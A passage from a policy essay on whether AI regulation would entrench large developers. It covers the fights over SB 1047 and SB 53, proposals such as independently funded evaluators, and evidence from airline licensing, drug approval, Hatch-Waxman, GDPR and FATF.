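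Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded after years of covering technology companies that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fear of AI. But sincere people may not notice when the rules they propose suit their employer.

#### The fight over SB 1047

Large developers have often fought regulation. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

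The theory of raising rivals' costs also predicts that the largest companies will oppose a law that applies only to them, because it raises their costs and leaves most of their competitors alone. Supporters of regulation sometimes cite their opposition as proof that AI laws don't help incumbents, but these companies might still welcome a licence that everyone needed.

SB 53, the Californian law that followed in 2025, is a better test of Anthropic. Its main duties apply to Anthropic but not to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and Sacks accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy" a few weeks later. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone.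 Clark had the better argument on the text of this law. Sacks made a stronger objection in August 2026, when he said that a federal body testing every model before release would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues (quoted in Freedom Bunker's partisan account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

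#### The critics' interests

The critics have money at stake too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups. In 2023 it announced that it would donate to political candidates who shared its views on technology, and in 2025 it helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. Another main donor was Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had signed the post calling for something like the IAEA two years earlier.

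Meta has published open-weight models, which a licensing regime would restrict more heavily than hosted ones. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a limit on training would reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has an interest in start-ups.

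One writer calls the tactic of warning about capture to prevent regulation *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation. But the merits of Sacks's point about the cartel and Amodei's point about the speed of AI don't depend on Sacks's investments or Amodei's company.

### Remedies

#### Independent money for evaluators

Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could use the fund to hire evaluators and assign them at random. Developers then couldn't choose their evaluators or threaten to replace them.

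Pollution auditing provides good evidence that this works. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI evaluators don't have an agreed standard to measure against, so random checks would be harder, but the payment rule could be copied directly.

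Having several competing evaluators would also end what ChinaTalk calls METR's "monopoly on trust". ChinaTalk mentions a kind of jury duty in which AI researchers would take turns as evaluators. They would know the technology, but many would work in the industry.

#### Rules on conflicts of interest

An agency could require its staff and evaluators to disclose shares, donors, recent employers and close relatives in the industry, and could bar them from cases in which they had an interest. It could also make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they had regulated.

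Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small group of qualified people. Someone who has just left a frontier developer may be the best person to inspect one. Assigning that person to a different developer doesn't solve the problem, because the two companies compete. Higher pay and a career inside the agency would help more, since officials who expect to stay have less reason to please a future employer.

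#### Public records

If an agency published its meeting minutes, drafts and the comments it received, people could see when a company's text ended up in a standard. Most of Wei's experts doubted that transparency was enough, and Stigler's theory explains why: a customer who won't read a bill to save $10 won't read the minutes either. But journalists and competitors will, and they can tell everyone else. The agency would have to leave out trade secrets and security flaws, and companies would probably claim that many of their comments contained both.

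#### Seats for small companies and civil society

Small developers and public-interest groups need to take part before a draft is written, because the first version usually determines what everyone argues about later. They also need money to attend. Stipends of $100,000 each for ten members would cost an agency $1 million a year.

Giving start-ups and charities seats doesn't guarantee that they will vote independently. A start-up that rents its model from OpenAI or has Nvidia as an investor may be reluctant to vote against that company, and some charities depend on donors who made their money in AI. Adding members also slows decisions, which is a problem when models change several times a year.

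#### Antitrust supervision

If Congress allows companies to agree to slow down, it could extend the ban on price-fixing and boycotts to those agreements, make them expire after six months unless the government renews them, and require the notices to be published once the immediate danger has passed. The Justice Department should be able to object to an agreement that harms competition, as well as one that increases risk. CAISI could give the department the technical help it would need to judge whether a shorter delay would be enough.

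Agreements could also exempt any company well behind the frontier. This would make the agreements less useful to a cartel, because small competitors could keep improving and undercut the leaders. The safety risk would be low at first but would grow as those companies caught up, so the exemption would have to depend on how capable a company's models are rather than on a fixed list of companies.

An American antitrust exemption would not bind other countries. The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, and it could fine American developers for a pact that affected European customers, even if Washington had approved it. Developers that wanted to coordinate a worldwide slowdown would need permission from several competition authorities, or a rule from the governments themselves.

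## What regulation did to competition in other industries

Governments have imposed licences, product approvals and heavy compliance duties on other industries for decades, so the entrenchment argument can be checked against how competition changed there. Most of the research compares an industry before and after a rule took effect. The better studies add a comparison group that the rule didn't cover.

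### Airlines before 1978

American aviation had the strictest control of entry. From 1938 to 1978 an airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly a route between states, and the Board also controlled fares. Applicants had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled domestic airline and granted none. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the number of large airlines from 16 in 1938 to 10.

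Economists could compare fares that the Civil Aeronautics Board regulated with fares it didn't, because the Board had no authority over flights within a single state. In the mid-1970s, flying the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco, where a local airline competed freely, cost about $19. Flying the 399 miles from Boston to Washington, a route the Board regulated, cost about $42, nearly twice as much per mile. Some of that gap would have existed anyway, because California has better weather and busier routes.

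Congress ended the Board's control over routes and fares in stages, starting in 1978. Alfred Kahn, the economist who had chaired the Board, later wrote that the average fare per mile fell by 30 percent after inflation between 1976 and 1990. Deregulation caused only part of this drop, because fares had already been falling as jets replaced propeller aircraft. Kahn cited estimates that deregulation left fares 10 to 18 percent lower than the Board's old formulas would have produced.

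Abolishing the licence opened the airline market only for a time. Most of the airlines founded in the next few years failed or sold out to larger ones. The established airlines held the airport gates, and some owned the computer systems that travel agents used for bookings, which tended to list their owners' flights first. By 2015, after a series of mergers, four airlines carried about 80 percent of domestic passengers. An AI market without licences could also stay concentrated if a few companies controlled the chips and the customers.

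The Board's licences did little for safety, which was the job of a separate regulator, the FAA. New airlines still had to satisfy the FAA after 1978, and the accident rate kept falling. However, the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents, so competition may make airlines somewhat less safe by lowering their profits. An AI regulator could likewise assess whether a developer is careful without deciding whether the market needs another one.

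### New drugs after 1962

Drug approval is closer to what supporters of AI licensing have in mind. Under a 1938 law, an American drug company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies now had to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked and wait for the FDA to approve it.

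The economist Sam Peltzman found that American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. But the decline had begun around 1960, before Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, and the industry may have run short of easy discoveries.

Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where drug regulation was lighter. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly halved it.

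In a 1990 paper, Thomas estimated the effect separately for smaller and larger companies, again using Britain as the comparison. Innovation collapsed at the smaller American companies. The largest also became somewhat less productive, but they faced fewer new competing drugs, and the extra sales more than made up for the lost productivity. This is the best evidence for the entrenchment argument in any of these industries, because it measures the gain to the incumbents as well as the loss to everyone else. Britain isn't a perfect control, since it set up its own committee on drug safety in 1963, which would tend to make Thomas's estimate too small.

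Fewer new drugs reached the market after the 1962 law, but the number of useful ones didn't necessarily fall. The law also applied to drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the FDA had finished reviewing about 3,300 of them and judged 1,051 ineffective. The safety gain is harder to measure than the thalidomide story suggests, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

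Small companies eventually returned to drug development. In recent years they have originated more than half of the new drugs approved in the United States, though many license the drug to a large company, or sell themselves to one, before it reaches patients. Patents make this possible, because a company that spends ten years on trials can still expect several years of protected sales. An AI developer has no such protection, and competitors may match its model within a year.

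### A cheaper route for generic drugs

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made drug approval much easier for newcomers without lowering the standard for new drugs. Before then, a company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 usually had to produce its own evidence that the drug was safe and worked, even though the original maker had already done so. Now the company has to show that its copy contains the same active ingredient and delivers it into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount. A test on a few dozen healthy volunteers is often enough, and the FDA relies on the original trials for evidence that the drug is safe and works.

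The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that generics had grown from 19 percent of prescription medicine in 1984, measured in units such as tablets, to 43 percent in 1996. They now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. Part of the growth came from earlier repeals of state laws that stopped pharmacists from substituting generics, and from insurers pushing patients towards cheaper drugs. The shorter wait for generics is more direct evidence of the Act's effect. Before the Act, a generic version of a top-selling drug typically appeared more than three years after the patent expired, if at all. Afterwards, the gap was under three months.

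The number of competitors also mattered a great deal for prices. A 2019 FDA analysis found that a generic with a single maker cost 39 percent less than the brand-name drug had. With four makers the difference was 79 percent, and with six or more it was over 95 percent. AI models aren't identical, so their prices would probably respond less, but the figures suggest that shutting out the third or fourth competitor can be expensive for buyers.

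In return, brand-name companies got benefits that included up to five extra years of patent protection to make up for time lost in testing and review. Some of them later paid generic companies to delay releasing their products. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission estimated that these deals were costing Americans $3.5 billion a year. Some generic companies also acted dishonestly. In 1989 investigators found that some had bribed FDA officials to speed up their applications.

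An AI agency could copy the idea by letting a developer rely on the safety tests of an approved model when its own is sufficiently similar. This would suit a company that had only fine-tuned the approved model, although someone would have to retest the safeguards, because even light fine-tuning can remove them. It would be harder to apply to a model trained from scratch. Blood tests can show that a generic drug is equivalent to the original, but no comparable test can establish that two models behave alike. Two models with the same scores might still differ in ways that affect safety.

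### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how companies handle personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. It does not require companies to get a licence before entering a market, so it shows how compliance duties alone can affect competition in a technology market.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which outside vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average had fallen from 14.5 vendors per site to about 12.5.

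The concentration index is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. The score for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, in a week. In advertising it rose from 348 to 436, or 25 percent. These scores are low, partly because most sites use several vendors at once. In visitor measurement, which was already highly concentrated, the score rose by 239 points, from 4,116 to 4,355. At the time, American authorities looked closely at mergers that added 100 points in such a market.

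Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6 percent. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google.

Higher fixed costs can't explain much of this, because a week is too short for small vendors to go out of business. Website owners were choosing which vendors to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that large ones may have offered a better product or lower legal risk. A hospital buying AI software could reason the same way. The forty-person hospital company might then lose customers to OpenAI even under a law that exempted it from every duty.

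#### Did the effect last?

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall concentration score had roughly returned to their starting levels. Advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated, and sites still used 6 percent fewer advertising vendors. The later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, has the same finding.

That is only limited comfort to supporters of regulation. Websites may have gone back to their old vendors because nobody was enforcing the law. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 percent a year beforehand, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting loss. Because Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, they put more weight on their one-week figures.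 They also couldn't observe prices, so they measured the structure of the market instead.

Website traffic, by contrast, fell further over time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries and reports that weekly visits were down 4.9 percent after three months and 10 percent after eighteen. The smallest sites were among those that lost the most, and losses grew as enforcement increased, though use rose significantly at nearly a quarter of the sites. Together with the vendor study, this suggests that an unenforced rule may do only temporary harm to small companies, which is little reassurance about an AI agency that intends to enforce its rules.

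#### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect. It tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about 32 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers for the same paper, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

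Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been cleaning up its app store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it removed large numbers of outdated apps for the first time. By the researchers' figures, the store lost about 600,000 apps between late March and the end of April 2018, before the GDPR took effect, and another 750,000 between 19 May and October. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, continued a slow decline that began in 2016.

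The Oxford researchers make the stronger argument about apps that disappeared. The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up couldn't have affected. The fall began in 2017 on both stores. Janßen and colleagues take this early start as a sign that developers anticipated the law, but a maturing market would look much the same.

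Some of the missing new apps would probably have been worthwhile. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32 percent. That figure comes from a model, depends on the GDPR having caused the fall, and leaves out the value of privacy. Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though that trend had begun earlier.

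### Banks and the rules on dirty money

The closest international precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which grades countries on their defences against money laundering. Most of the damage to small competitors came from banks that went further than FATF had asked.

To pay a supplier in New York, a bank in Belize usually needs a correspondent, a larger foreign bank that holds an account for it and passes on its payments. The correspondent has to check the smaller bank's controls and watch its transactions, and a mistake can be very expensive. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. If checking a client costs, say, $80,000 a year and the client brings in $50,000 in fees, the correspondent will close the account even when the client has done nothing wrong.

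Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money lost more of these banks. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about three quarters of large international banks said they had been cutting correspondent relationships. The International Monetary Fund reported that by the spring of 2016 only two of Belize's nine banks still had full correspondent services.

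Companies that send migrants' money home had similar trouble. In 2013 Barclays told many of them that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, won a court order that kept its account open for a time. The others had to find another bank.

These figures don't isolate FATF's effect, because banks were also saving capital after the financial crisis, leaving unprofitable countries and trying to avoid breaking American sanctions. In 2016 Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki studied a narrower effect using data from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. When FATF put a country on its grey list, the number of payments the country received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent, while the number it sent did not change. The data don't show whether the missing payments were legitimate ones, such as wages and trade, or the kind FATF is meant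 to stop, such as bribes, so the drop could be a harm or a success. The benefits of the wider system are also unclear. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize and freeze less than 1 percent of laundered criminal money.

In 2014 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) told banks to judge clients case by case rather than drop whole groups, but it couldn't change how profitable each client was. In AI, cloud providers and chip sellers would be in the banks' position. If an agency's members fined a cloud provider whenever a customer broke the rules, the provider would have good reason to drop small customers in countries it knew little about. The members could reduce this danger by promising not to fine providers that had completed specified checks, and by keeping those checks cheap.

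### Which companies support regulation

If regulation helps large companies, we would expect some of them to ask for it. In 2009, Philip Morris supported strict new tobacco rules that Congress was considering, while its smaller rivals fought them. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) examines whether this was typical, using the reports that US law requires lobbyists to file.

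In one model, large companies back a rule that mainly raises fixed costs, but companies of every size oppose a rule that raises only the cost of each unit sold.

The study started with almost 2.3 million reports from 1999 to 2020 and kept 127,850 that concerned relevant regulations and came from companies with published accounts. It classified 3,086 of these by hand, according to whether each company wanted stricter or looser rules, and trained software to classify the rest. This is harder than searching for the word "support", because a company that supports a resolution to overturn a pollution rule opposes the rule.

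Larger companies were more likely to want stricter rules, especially in concentrated industries, but the effect in the 2024 draft is tiny. Among companies in the same sector and year, one with ten times the sales of another was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to be in favour. In an article about their newer results, Macedoni and Weinberger report that, among companies with the same amount of capital, support was 12 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of sales than at the 25th.

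Part of the difference probably comes from holding capital constant, because companies with a lot of plant and equipment tend to oppose new rules. The newer work also uses a different set of reports, about 20,000 that mention regulatory costs. Even so, a result that grows this much between versions depends heavily on the researchers' choices.

The sorting software's results also warrant some doubt. Of the reports with a clear position that Macedoni and Weinberger read themselves, 79 percent favoured stricter rules, compared with 97 percent in the larger set that the software sorted. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, in the newsletter klementoninvesting, gives about two thirds. The draft also describes ExxonMobil as favouring stricter rules in every case where its position was clear, which is surprising given the company's record on climate policy. For the newer version, Macedoni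 and Weinberger checked a separate sample by hand and found no systematic bias.

The direction of the result is believable and fits the theory. But "small" here means small among publicly listed companies, so the study leaves out most start-ups. A lobbying report also can't show a company's motive. Macedoni and Weinberger tested other explanations, such as a wish to look responsible, and found that company size still mattered.

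The abstract of the newest version of *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) reports that companies tend to oppose regulation if they have high debts and equipment that is hard to use for anything else. In the paper's 2024 draft, companies that rely on intangible assets such as software were more likely to support regulation. It isn't clear what these findings imply for frontier developers, because their most valuable asset is software, but some of them and their partners have also borrowed heavily to build data centres. Such a company might support a requirement for expensive audits but oppose a limit on training that left its chips idle.

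Macedoni and Weinberger also conclude that if the largest companies prefer costly rules, their influence could make international standards stricter, particularly where governments listen to them most. People who worry about corporate influence usually expect it to weaken standards, but an AI agency would then also have to watch for excessive ones.

### How closely an AI agency would resemble these cases

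| Rule | Entry control | Compliance cost | Effect on competition | Safety benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline licences, 1938–1978 | Almost total for new scheduled airlines | Long hearings, usually for nothing | Higher fares and no new large airlines | Little, because the FAA handled safety |
| Drug approval after 1962 | Permission for each new drug | Very high | Small companies' innovation collapsed, while the largest gained sales | Removed many ineffective drugs; extra safety is hard to measure |
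| Hatch-Waxman Act, 1984 | Permission, by a shorter route | Low for copies | Generics' share more than doubled in twelve years | Kept the standard for new drugs |
| GDPR, 2018 | None | Moderate | Vendors more concentrated for some months, and longer in advertising; effect on apps disputed | Some gain in privacy |
| FATF's standards | None directly, but banks can refuse clients | High for each client a bank checks | Small banks and poor countries lost links | Better laws, but little evidence of less dirty money |

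A licence to release a frontier model would share the main features of drug approval: expensive tests, a wait before any sales, and a regulator that can refuse approval. But the FDA can judge drugs more reliably, because a trial can show whether patients recover, while tests of AI are immature. Drug companies also have patents that make the wait worthwhile. For both reasons, licensing would probably be harder on a new AI company than on a new drug company.

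A falling compute ceiling or a laboratory with exclusive rights would be more like the Civil Aeronautics Board, since a newcomer could do nothing to qualify. Unlike these proposals, however, the Board had no safety reason to keep newcomers out.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois impose their heaviest duties only on large companies, but the GDPR also applies to small companies, with only minor exceptions. Its record is a poor guide to the effects of the state laws and a better guide to the effects of rules with low thresholds. The preference for well-known suppliers could appear under either kind of law, because customers choose their own suppliers.

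Jurisdictional certification would share FATF's main weakness, which is that a company can suffer because of its government's failings and its suppliers' caution. It could be harsher than FATF if members stopped all AI trade with a listed country, since FATF only asks members to consider a country's grey listing when they assess risks.

None of these studies measures how much making AI safer would be worth. Drug approval protects the people who take the drug, and the GDPR protects people whose data companies hold, but a frontier model could do catastrophic harm to people who had never used it. If that danger is real, reducing it could justify a loss of competition that keeping airline routes orderly could not.

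Congress took 40 years to relax airline licensing and 22 years to give generic drugs a cheaper route to approval, although each change needed only one legislature. A treaty would be harder to amend, and the companies it protected could lobby every member government.
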